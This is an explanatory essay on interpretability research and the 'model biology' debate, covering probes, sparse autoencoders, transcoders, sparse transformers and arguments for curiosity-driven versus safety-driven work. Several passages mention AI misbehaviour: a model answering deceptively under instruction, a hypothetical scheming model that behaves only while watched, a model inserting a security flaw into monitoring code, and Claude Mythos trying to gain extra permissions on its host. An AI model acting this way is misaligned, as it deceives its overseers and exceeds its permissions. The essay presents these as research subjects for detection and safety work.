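# Studying language models as natural science: the "model biology" argument and its value for AI safety

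## What researchers mean by the biology of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets. Nobody knows in much detail what those numbers do. Model biology is the empirical study of what happens inside trained models and what drives their behaviour, using methods that its practitioners compare to a biologist's. Much of it belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which uses a model's internal numbers to explain its behaviour. Researchers disagree about why the work is worth doing, and especially about whether it helps make AI safe.

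### Grown, not built

Programmers write the instructions that ordinary software follows. Language models are instead trained, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. Engineers start with random weights and a vast stock of text. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and a separate algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely. This process repeats trillions of times. People choose the network's general design, the text and the algorithm, but not the weights. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

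Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his co-founder Chris Olah. Their developers are like gardeners, who choose the species, soil and trellis but cannot predict a plant's exact shape.

The comparison with gardening fails in one respect, because a researcher can examine a model more fully than a gardener can examine a plant. Anyone who has a model's weights can read all of them, record every intermediate result as the model processes any text, and change any number to see what happens. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. Even with this access, researchers lack an account of what the numbers mean.

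### From text to the next token

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and each part computes something from the lists and adds the result back on:

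h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h stands for the lists as they enter the layer and h″ for the lists as they leave it. Each part only adds to the lists, so at any depth they equal the original lists plus everything the earlier parts have added. This makes it much easier to break the computation into its parts.

Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. For each position, it scores the positions up to that point for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and combines information from those positions in those proportions. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and the next sentence breaks off after "Aunt", attention can carry "Sally" forward to that final "Aunt", where the model predicts the next word.

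The MLP works on each position separately and consists of many neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by its own weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function (in the original design, this turns negative totals into zero). The result determines how strongly the neuron adds its own pattern of numbers to the list. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

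Activations are the numbers that the network computes as it processes an input. They change with each input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Most of the instruments below work on activations.

### The instruments

A researcher could label a neuron "blue" if it produced a large number whenever the text mentioned blue, and if changing that number pushed the output towards or away from blue things. Some neurons are this easy to label, but Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers turned to language models, most of the neurons they examined responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

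The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space with a thousand dimensions can hold at most a thousand directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept has its own direction, the network can store far more than a thousand concepts with a little interference between them. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several meanings can arise in other ways.

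Researchers look for features, which are directions or units in a model's activations that tend to respond to one recognisable concept. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper that popularised the biological comparison, compares features to cells but warns that features, unlike cells, are not well defined.

**Probes**, the oldest of the instruments, are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. For example, researchers might collect the activations for a few thousand statements, half of them true, train a probe to tell the true ones from the false ones, and test it on new statements. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviewed the method's promises and shortcomings when it was already a standard tool for studying language models. A successful probe shows that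 the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract, but probing can only detect information that researchers thought to look for.

**Sparse autoencoders** do not need a list of candidate concepts. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers train it to reconstruct the original activations accurately while using few features at once, then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it. Amodei's examples include a feature for hedging or hesitating and one for music genres that express discontent. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. The labels need careful interpretation because Barez and colleagues report evidence that many of the features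 these networks extract play no causal part in the model's behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder describes a network's state at one point, but not how the network got from one state to the next. A **transcoder** addresses this by using sparse features to imitate one part of a model's computation, usually an MLP. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) showed that transcoders were about as accurate and as readable as sparse autoencoders on models of up to 1.4 billion weights. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and every later one, which shortens the chains of features a researcher has to follow.

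Researchers replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder to build a replacement model, whose parts people can at least partly read. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works on a small 18-layer model. With their largest transcoder, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded easy cases. Even if the outputs always matched, the replacement model could reach them by different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this problem in a toy network whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder replaced a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual pressure to keep few features active encouraged this.

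**Attribution graphs** are diagrams of which features influenced which others as a model produced one output. Each arrow's strength is the activation of the feature at its tail multiplied by the weight of the connection. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which uses an invented name, and the model completed the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths that start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, and converge on features that promote "DAG".

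Full graphs can have millions of arrows. The researchers prune them, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the behaviour explained by about a fifth, and then group similar features by hand. Each graph covers only one prompt. A joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) compares a graph to the record of a single run of a program. It can show how a model added 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds in general.

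Researchers test such hypotheses on the original model with **interventions**, which are deliberate changes to the model's activations made to find out what those activations cause. They can remove a feature, swap in activations from a different prompt, or add something that was not there. Steering is an intervention that adds or subtracts a concept's direction while the model runs. In a well-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

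Interventions give the strongest evidence of the five, but a part can matter even if removing it changes nothing. Quanta Magazine describes networks in which several separate groups of components do the same job, and others in which the remaining components take over when researchers switch one off.

### Information that is present but unused

A model's activations contain a great deal of information that has no effect on its output, so probes are not enough on their own, even though they take little compute and are often accurate. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the final layer to predict the right answer, using only trials on which the model had just given a wrong one. In one setting the probe succeeded 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, so the final layer often contained the correct answer even though the model had output something else.

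A probe may also detect something other than what its makers intended. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect nouns but may only be identifying individual words. A probe that only identified words would still score well, because most words usually belong to one grammatical category.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap more directly. They studied a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that appeared on both lists flipped between 13% and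 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The order held when the team ranked features on half of the data and tested on the rest, though the difference between the first two groups shrank to 12% against 8.5%. The probe therefore gave some indication of what the model relied on, but was a poor guide to it.

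Activations can also affect a model's output when probes recover little from them. In a vision model that counted objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places in the middle layers where swapping activations changed the count, although probes could recover little about the count there. An intervention shows that an activation matters but not what information it carries, so careful studies use both interventions and probes.

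### What Anthropic's method leaves out

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is the largest demonstration of these tools, and it openly describes what they miss. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, through a replacement model with 30 million features. For each prompt, they made the replacement's output match the original's exactly by adding error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret these nodes. When one prompt requested malicious code in scrambled spelling, error nodes made up almost the whole graph over the scrambled words, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

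The method also copies attention patterns from the original run without explaining them. In Ameisen and colleagues' Aunt Sally example, the graph shows that the model produced "Sally" because the word appeared earlier in the text. It doesn't show why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer back to option B but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct.

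Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is an informal estimate, and the team chose the prompts, so it does not measure how much of the model's behaviour the method can explain. The paper's case studies are successes, which the team calls "undoubtedly a biased sample", and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The team offers them as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in a particular case but not how widely it operates.

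Follow-up interventions on the original model make the successes more credible, but they are a coarse check, because researchers usually change whole groups of features at once and look for the expected direction of effect. When Ameisen and colleagues compared the replacement model with the original more systematically, the two responded to the same disturbance in fairly similar ways one layer later, but the differences grew over the layers after that. The work was also slow, taking a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

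### Two uses of "model biology"

In its broader and more common sense, the phrase means studying networks as biologists study organisms, by observing them, cataloguing their parts, and experimenting on them to find out how they work. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism* (2026) quotes Anthropic's Josh Batson, who told MIT Technology Review, "It's not like math or physics." Such a study can start without a practical worry, for example by asking how a model completes an acronym.

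Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team uses the phrase for a narrower purpose. In its December 2025 statement of research priorities, model biology means starting from something a model did and investigating what drove it. The team gives the example of a model that introduces a security flaw into monitoring code. How its developers ought to respond depends on whether the model was scheming or merely confused. The methods are not narrower, since the team is willing to work from a model's written reasoning, for instance by deleting a sentence, letting the model continue afresh many times, and counting how often the final answer changes.

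The two uses reflect a dispute about what the research is for. Some researchers hold that the structures inside trained networks are new scientific objects that deserve study for their own sake. Others argue that safety needs a basic science of networks, because methods for controlling these systems will be unreliable until researchers understand how the systems work. The Google DeepMind team wants to tie the science to concrete safety tasks, on which researchers can tell whether they are making progress. Critics reply that the research, however interesting, diverts effort from safety.

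## The case for studying networks for their own sake

*In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) gives the fullest recent argument for studying networks as scientific objects. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, wrote it in reply to Google DeepMind's plan to tie the work to safety tasks. He presented it as a talk at an interpretability workshop in December 2025 and published it the same month.

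### Bau's defence of curiosity

Bau divides his lab's research into three kinds. The first is adversarial. A model's output can differ from what its activations represent, and researchers want a kind of lie detector for such cases. The second is meant to increase what people know, so that they can keep learning and thinking for themselves in a world full of capable AI. The third is scientific, and includes questions such as how a model represents a fact, or a meaning that doesn't depend on any one language.

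The talk defends the scientific work, but Bau thinks increasing human knowledge matters most. He recommends a chess study led by Lisa Schut, which Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, described to 80,000 Hours in 2025. Schut and her colleagues found chess problems that the program AlphaZero could solve and grandmasters could not, and they built lessons around them. The grandmasters, who included former world champions, learned a strategic concept that AlphaZero had developed on its own. Nanda knows of no other case of researchers extracting superhuman knowledge from a model in this way.

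Bau argues that AI is worth studying because it gives people a second clear example of rational thought. Until now they had only their own, and with a single example nobody can separate what thinking requires from what merely happens to be human. Researchers can also take AI apart, he says, and inspect every calculation and every moment of its learning.

The second example depends on the first, because language models learn from text that people wrote. If a model and a person share a mechanism, any thinker might need it, or the model might just have absorbed it from its training text. Models that learn from photographs make a cleaner comparison, because photographs record far less human thought. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported curve-detecting neurons in several image-recognition networks, and neuroscientists believe that brains contain curve detectors too.

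Bau makes his case for curiosity with a story about glass. By 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, in Venice, were grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1608 the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of it the next year, built his own and raised the magnification from three times to twenty. From a bell tower he showed the Venetian senators ships fifty miles away, and they saw the military value and doubled his salary. Then he turned the instrument on the sky out of curiosity and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to explore out of curiosity too, using tools they built for practical jobs.

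### Evolution and the microscope

Anthropic's 2025 paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches a similar position through a comparison with biology. Lindsey and colleagues point out that natural selection is a simple principle but produces highly intricate organisms. Training algorithms are also simple, and people design them, yet the mechanisms they produce appear to be complex. According to Nanda, both processes work through a vast number of small nudges, training towards better prediction and selection towards better survival. Neither process favours results that people can understand. He adds that biology has been very fruitful despite having few elegant laws like those of physics.

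Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who started much of this research, has worked on the comparison with biology the longest. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he likened interpretability to "alien biology" and its practitioners to the first anatomists, who had to describe what they found before they had principles to organise it. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he answered people who find deep learning scientifically dull because making a model bigger so often works better than a clever idea. Olah finds it beautiful in the way biology is. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he said "the beauty is that the simplicity generates complexity" and compared the complaint to dismissing evolution as a few simple rules run for a long time.

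*Zoom In* observes that new fields have often begun when an instrument let scientists see a familiar thing in much finer detail. This can take time. Microscopes attracted little interest for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. Hooke's discovery was a description, not a measurement or a theory, and *Zoom In* takes this as encouragement for a field whose members worry that their work looks too qualitative to count as science.

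People remember the microscope because it succeeded, so its history can't show that the next instrument will. Research can also go wrong after a promising start. *Zoom In* gives the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. A microscope also enlarges the specimen itself, whereas a transcoder learns a substitute for part of the network, so some of what researchers see may come from the substitute rather than the network.

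One good reason to describe networks before theorising about them is that a researcher with a theory can easily find false support for it. Olah's example is a vision model that recognises dog heads. The layer just before its dog-head detector has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Because these parts together predict a dog head very well, a researcher who trains a probe on that earlier layer will find a "dog-head detector" there, even though the layer may contain no such feature. Olah prefers to start with small pieces and work up. Lindsey and colleagues also want to make as few assumptions as possible, so that they can find things they did not expect. They think they found mechanisms they would not have guessed, but nobody can check this because they did not write down their guesses beforehand.

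A researcher can accept all of this and still want the science for practical reasons. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues sometimes seem to be inventing "the biology of neural networks", and added that he wants to apply it to worrying behaviour in models to learn whether people should be concerned.

### The argument in four premises

Neither Bau nor Olah sets the case out formally. Reconstructed, it runs roughly as follows.

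1. Trained networks are a new kind of object.
2. They contain structure that nobody designed.
3. Researchers can find that structure by experiment.
4. Knowledge of that structure is worth having, whatever its use.

If all four premises hold, networks deserve study even if the results never make AI safer or more useful. The first three premises are empirical, and the fourth is a value judgement.

Networks are new because of what they can do. As Olah told the Lex Fridman Podcast, people now own artefacts that do things no programmer knows how to write a program to do. In that sense, the first premise, that networks are new objects, is hard to deny. Networks are not new in being made of ordinary arithmetic or in being grown. People have long grown things they did not understand, such as the tomato plant that Martin Wattenberg of Harvard used as a comparison in Quanta Magazine.

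Nanda's favourite example of structure that nobody designed is a small network he trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. He found that the network represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added two numbers by using trigonometric identities to combine their rotations. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said such finds can be expected because training settles on algorithms that are natural to express in the network's architecture, and he thinks these tend to make sense to people.

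The claim that "nobody designed" these networks needs qualifying. Olah points out that engineers built convolutional networks, the standard design for images when he began, to use the same weights at every position in a picture. The equivalent in animals, the repeated segments and symmetries of their bodies, had to evolve. Transformers leave more of this structure to training. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, apply the evolutionary comparison to the research field instead of the single network. They argue that deep learning's success is best explained as a form of cultural evolution, by looking at how the whole population of algorithms has changed over time. On their account, many people's choices determined much of what makes a network work before its training began. The training text is also human work. The narrower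 premise that nobody wrote the particular mechanisms researchers find in the weights still holds, for example in Nanda's clock-face network.

Olah and colleagues ran several experiments to test whether certain neurons detect curves at particular angles. When they generated images to activate one of these neurons as strongly as possible, the images were full of curves. The photographs that activated it most contained curves at the expected angle, and artificial curves activated it too. When they gradually rotated an image, the neuron stopped responding and the detector for the next angle began to respond. Finally, they set a group of weights by hand, following their own account of how the network detects curves, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. Any of these tests could have contradicted their account. They argue that claims about small circuits are falsifiable, like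 claims in natural science, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change.

The drawback of this approach is that its claims are small. A curve detector is far removed from anything a user of the network would notice, and the methods for language models have so far explained only a fraction of what those models do. Olah describes the unexplained remainder as a kind of dark matter, which researchers may never be able to observe with any instrument. Nanda once hoped that researchers might understand nearly everything important inside a model, but he told 80,000 Hours that this ambition "hasn't really panned out". Neither of them sees this as a reason to abandon the work. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) reminded an audience of AI researchers that biologists did not give up on cells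 because cells were difficult. The premise is sound if it means that researchers can find some of the structure, but the evidence is mixed on whether that part is stable enough to build a science on.

One argument for studying neural networks is that understanding them is worthwhile whatever its use. Olah writes in *Interpretability Dreams* that safety is his group's goal, but that the beauty inside networks would make the work worthwhile even if safety concerns were less pressing. Bau says much the same about his questions about thinking. No experiment can show that they are right, but many people already accept the principle in other fields, such as astronomy, where few taxpayers expect a practical return from the study of distant galaxies.

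The premise is too broad as it stands, though. The grains on a beach also have a structure that nobody designed and that experiments could reveal, but hardly anyone thinks it is worth years of work. Networks differ because their structure produces behaviour that, until recently, only people were capable of. The value judgement therefore depends on the first premise and on Bau's claim that networks can teach us about intelligence in general.

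The case also depends on findings about one model applying to others. Companies replace their models every few months, so a detailed description of one retired model is of limited interest unless it also describes others. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if every species had its own kind of cell, biologists might study only a few important species. If networks differ in that way, they argued, researchers would have to choose a handful of important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

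Even if we grant all four premises, the argument shows only that networks are worth some study. It doesn't settle how many people should study them, or whether those people should include researchers who could be working directly on safety. The critics mainly object to how researchers are allocated, and someone can share that objection while agreeing with everything Olah says about beauty.

### Galileo's reasons

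A reader named Davi raised a different objection in the comments under Bau's essay. Davi wrote that Galileo had spent years on the deepest questions of his time and turned his telescope on the sky because he hoped it would help answer them, not out of idle curiosity. Bau agreed and edited a paragraph, though the essay still includes the line "Galileo was just curious". It now explains that Copernicus had placed the Sun at the centre some sixty years earlier, and that Galileo found the idea compelling while most philosophers dismissed it as a calculating trick.

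The old line and the new paragraph are compatible, because Galileo had a scientific reason to look up but no practical one. The correction does change what the story supports. It is now an argument for using a new instrument on a big open question that the instrument can help to answer, rather than for following whatever looks interesting. Another commenter, Dan, stressed that the telescope offered the prospect of definite answers where people had previously only been able to speculate. It did provide some, since Jupiter's moons showed that not everything in the heavens circles the Earth, though they did not show that the Earth moves.

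Bau ends by asking what thinking, belief, meaning, agency and consciousness are. It is hard to say what observation inside a network could do for these questions what the moons did for astronomy. The studies he cites address much smaller questions that experiments can answer, such as where a GPT model holds a factual association and whether researchers can edit it there. The case for curiosity is more convincing when it rests on these smaller questions, with answers to the larger ones as a hope.

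Davi's objection can be taken too far, because some researchers report good results from exploring without a question. Nanda told The Inside View that when he is too confused about a system to form a hypothesis, he plots things and follows "random things I'm curious about", and that this had been his most productive way of working. Olah thinks a field without settled concepts gains more from researchers who follow their own taste, including their sense of beauty, than from those who reason backwards from safety goals. These are the impressions of two successful people, and we don't have essays from those who explored this way and failed. But they make it plausible that researchers in a young field sometimes find a good question by exploring first.

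### Words borrowed from minds and organisms

Bau's essay often uses words like "thinking" and "intelligence", and a sceptic may suspect that its argument depends partly on them. Ibrahim and Cheng state this worry best in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025). They analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that describing language models in human terms is common and becoming more so. They accept that these terms are often useful, but worry about the underlying assumptions, which influence what researchers ask and which methods they try. One assumption is that a model's abilities should be measured in human-like ways. Another is that human-like approaches to training are best, which may lead researchers to have models reason in written steps and to neglect reasoning that stays within the activations.

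The objection has some force against Bau. He calls AI systems "thinking devices" and takes their existence to refute the view, which he traces to Aristotle, that only humans are rational. But the research is partly meant to find out whether, and in what sense, these systems think.

*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, a philosophical paper, makes a related criticism of interpretability itself. Interpretability methods typically match features and circuits with the categories of everyday psychology, and the paper argues that these matches are too fragile to rely on. It calls for researchers to combine these methods with severe tests of how models behave across many contexts.

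One reply is that a borrowed word does little harm when an experiment defines it. Lindsey and colleagues use "planning" a rhyme to mean that features for candidate rhyming words are active before the model begins the line, and that suppressing the model's preferred candidate changes the line it writes. The finding doesn't depend on the word. Ibrahim and Cheng themselves list steering models with mechanistic interpretability among the ways forward that avoid human assumptions. The objection that such words are fragile still applies, since an experiment on one couplet doesn't justify using the word everywhere. The risk of misreading also grows as findings reach a wider public. Anthropic titled its summary for general readers *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* and wrote there that Claude "decides" on the rhyming word, which many readers will take to mean more than the experiment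 supports.

Avoiding human vocabulary also doesn't settle what models are. The blogger Paul Jorion praises the observations in Lindsey and colleagues' paper and criticises its metaphors, but he believes that language models think in a similar way to people. He wants a single technical account of how both think, in terms of networks and learning.

The term "biology" carries assumptions, such as that each part has a function that selection gave it. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, Frank (2025) asks how similar the circuits of organisms and machine-learning systems are, and answers, "Mostly, we do not know." Olah tells readers to take his analogies "with a big grain of salt".

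The four premises don't mention minds or organisms, so they would still hold if psychological and biological terms both turned out to be misleading. Bau's claim about a second example of intelligence is easier to undermine, because it needs evidence that what happens inside a model resembles reasoning closely enough for the comparison to be informative. That evidence has to come from experiments on how models plan and reason.

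## The case that safety needs a basic science of networks

David Bau would want to know how language models work even if AI posed no danger to anyone. Other researchers want many of the same experiments because they doubt that anyone can make very capable AI safe without understanding it. If someone found an easy, reliable way to make AI safe without looking inside it, this safety argument would no longer hold, but Bau's curiosity would still be a reason to do the experiments.

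*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, a statement by the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the safety argument by comparing AI with earlier technologies. It says that technologies normally advance together with the science behind them, and that AI is an anomaly because understanding has not kept up. But steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot worked out what limits their efficiency. People can build useful machines without understanding them, so the argument also needs to explain why making AI safe would require understanding it.

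### Gao's two reasons

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives two such reasons in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal essay from December 2025. He calls research "ambitious" if it aims to fully understand how networks work. He was replying to researchers at other organizations who had given up on that aim.

Gao argues that knowing a model's mechanism can settle questions that its behaviour leaves open. For example, a scheming model may act just like an honest one as long as people are watching. He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values each time it runs, which gives the programmer one small and possibly misleading clue per run. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing at every step, and programmers who start using one often find that several of their assumptions were wrong.

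He also wants knowledge that will still apply when AI systems look very different from today's. Someone who knows why a safety method works can judge which changes would break it, and may get some warning before it fails. Gao compares relying on a method nobody understands to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears, without knowing how long the fix will last.

*The Story So Far*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 overview of the field, describes how Anthropic investigated why its model Claude Mythos sometimes took overly aggressive actions, such as trying to gain extra permissions on the computer it was running on. The researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active at those moments. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been restraining it. Knowing when a feature was active was not enough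 to predict what would happen without it. Anthropic learned this by experiment, though, so the case supports testing as much as it supports theory.

Amodei made the best-known appeal for this kind of research in 2025. He wants something like an MRI scan for AI, which could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power, and he described interpretability as being in a race with the growing intelligence of models. He bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. A scan requires less understanding than Gao calls for, since a doctor can find a tumour without a complete theory of the body. The goal was still bold, given how little of a model's behaviour Anthropic's methods could explain at the time.

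### Training a model that people can read

Much of Gao's optimism comes from his own team's work. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained new networks to be less tangled, instead of trying to untangle an existing one.

Almost all the weights in an ordinary, or dense, transformer are nonzero, so each neuron connects to nearly everything around it. The team trained small transformers on Python code, and after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

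The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task the researchers searched for a circuit, meaning the smallest set of nodes that could do the task alone. A node here is a neuron or one of the channels through which a layer reads and writes. Each node had a switch m, equal to 1 if the node stayed in the circuit and 0 if it didn't:

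x̃ = m·x + (1 − m)·x̄

Here x is the node's activation on the current input, x̄ is its average activation over the training text, and x̃ is the value the rest of the network receives. Switching a node off freezes it at its average, so it no longer carries information about the input. An automatic search then kept as few nodes as it could while holding the model's loss on the task at 0.15. On the usual measure of loss, this means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%, because e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86.

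A circuit is faithful if the model really uses it. To test this, the researchers froze everything outside a circuit, and the model could still do the task. When they froze only the circuit, performance fell severely. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Early in the network, one channel responds to any opening quotation mark and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first channel to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

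The team's circuit for brackets is better evidence for Gao's argument. The task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This is a poor way to count, because the same brackets produce a lower average in a longer text. The researchers predicted that very long nested lists would make the model fail, and they were right. Such lists also caused failures in dense models of similar ability, which the team had not analyzed. This is a very small example of what Gao hopes for, because understanding the mechanism in one model let the researchers predict a weakness that other models shared.

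The method is still far from working on the models people worry about. The team interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability. The researchers don't expect sparse models ever to rival the best models, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

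The researchers suggest two ways around this. One is to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and learn from them what to look for in stronger ones. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In an early test, they changed the channel for the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. They hope to use bridges on narrow but important behaviour in larger models, such as deception.

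Gao measures the field's progress against a well-known 2022 explanation of how a small language model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit in that explanation contains more than two dozen attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500, and the explanation leaves out the MLPs. Gao says his team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

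The newer circuits also pass a somewhat harder test. The 2022 researchers froze the unused parts at their average values over examples of the task. That average can still contain whatever the examples have in common, so the frozen parts may still help the model do the task. Gao's team used the average over all the training text, which contains much less information about the task.

The comparison still favors the new method unfairly, because the 2022 researchers were explaining an existing model, while Gao's team built models to be easy to explain. Gao concedes that this makes the two harder to compare, though he guesses that his methods will extend to existing models. The 16-fold reduction is a fairer measure of what sparsity achieves, since it comes from comparing sparse and dense models on the same tasks.

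### A score of zero

"Full understanding" is a vague goal, and researchers who pursue it might not notice when they stop making progress. Gao thinks measurement can prevent this. Researchers can write an explanation of when a feature is active, replace its real activations with the ones the explanation predicts, and see whether the model performs as well as before. They can test a hypothesis about a circuit by causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. If the hypothesis is right, the model's performance should not get worse.

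Gao admits, however, that the strongest metrics he and his colleagues can devise give every existing method a score of "precisely zero". He takes this to mean the field has plenty of room to improve, and he compares it to research on AI's capabilities, which has advanced very fast without an agreed definition of general intelligence. But a test on which every method scores zero can't show which of two methods is better, so all the progress Gao can point to is on weaker tests that he considers too lenient. He also sees a problem of incentives, because few people want to write a more rigorous paper if the circuit it reports may look no more impressive than an older one.

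Gao acknowledges that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the chosen circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) addresses this problem by looking for explanations of single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, including one of OpenAI's, can be explained individually, compared with a far lower fraction in dense models. This is progress from selected circuits towards whole networks, but only in networks that researchers deliberately made sparse.

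### A science of minds before a science of alignment

Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, makes a stronger claim than Gao. He thinks most of the important research on aligning a superintelligence (getting an AI far more capable than people to do what people want) can't properly start without a basic science of intelligence. He also thinks studying existing networks is the best way to get one.

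Part of the alignment problem is specifying what an AI should aim at. Bushnaq uses the standard example of asking an AI to copy a strawberry without destroying the world. Nobody can write that request in mathematics, and he thinks one reason is that "strawberry" and "destroying" are fuzzy concepts with no known mathematical form. Yet GPT-4 can answer questions about strawberries, so it must contain something that functions as the concept. If researchers understood it, they might be less confused about how to specify a goal.

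Another part is to make the AI pursue the chosen aim, which requires some idea of what a goal is inside a network. Bushnaq suspects that goals emerge over many steps of a model's operation, and he doesn't expect to find a neat "goal circuit" in today's models. He also suspects that researchers must first learn what happens in a single step. He compares the problem to predicting what a program will do if it runs for a year. That is almost hopeless without knowing the program's functions, and even knowing all of them may not be enough.

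Some readers accepted the general argument but doubted that interpretability would help in choosing an aim. One thought that researchers lack a solution because the problem is hard, not because they are confused. Another pointed out that a model's concept of human flourishing might differ slightly from ours, and that a superintelligence acting on it could turn that difference into a disaster. Bushnaq answered that he expected interpretability to reduce confusion about the problem, not to solve it.

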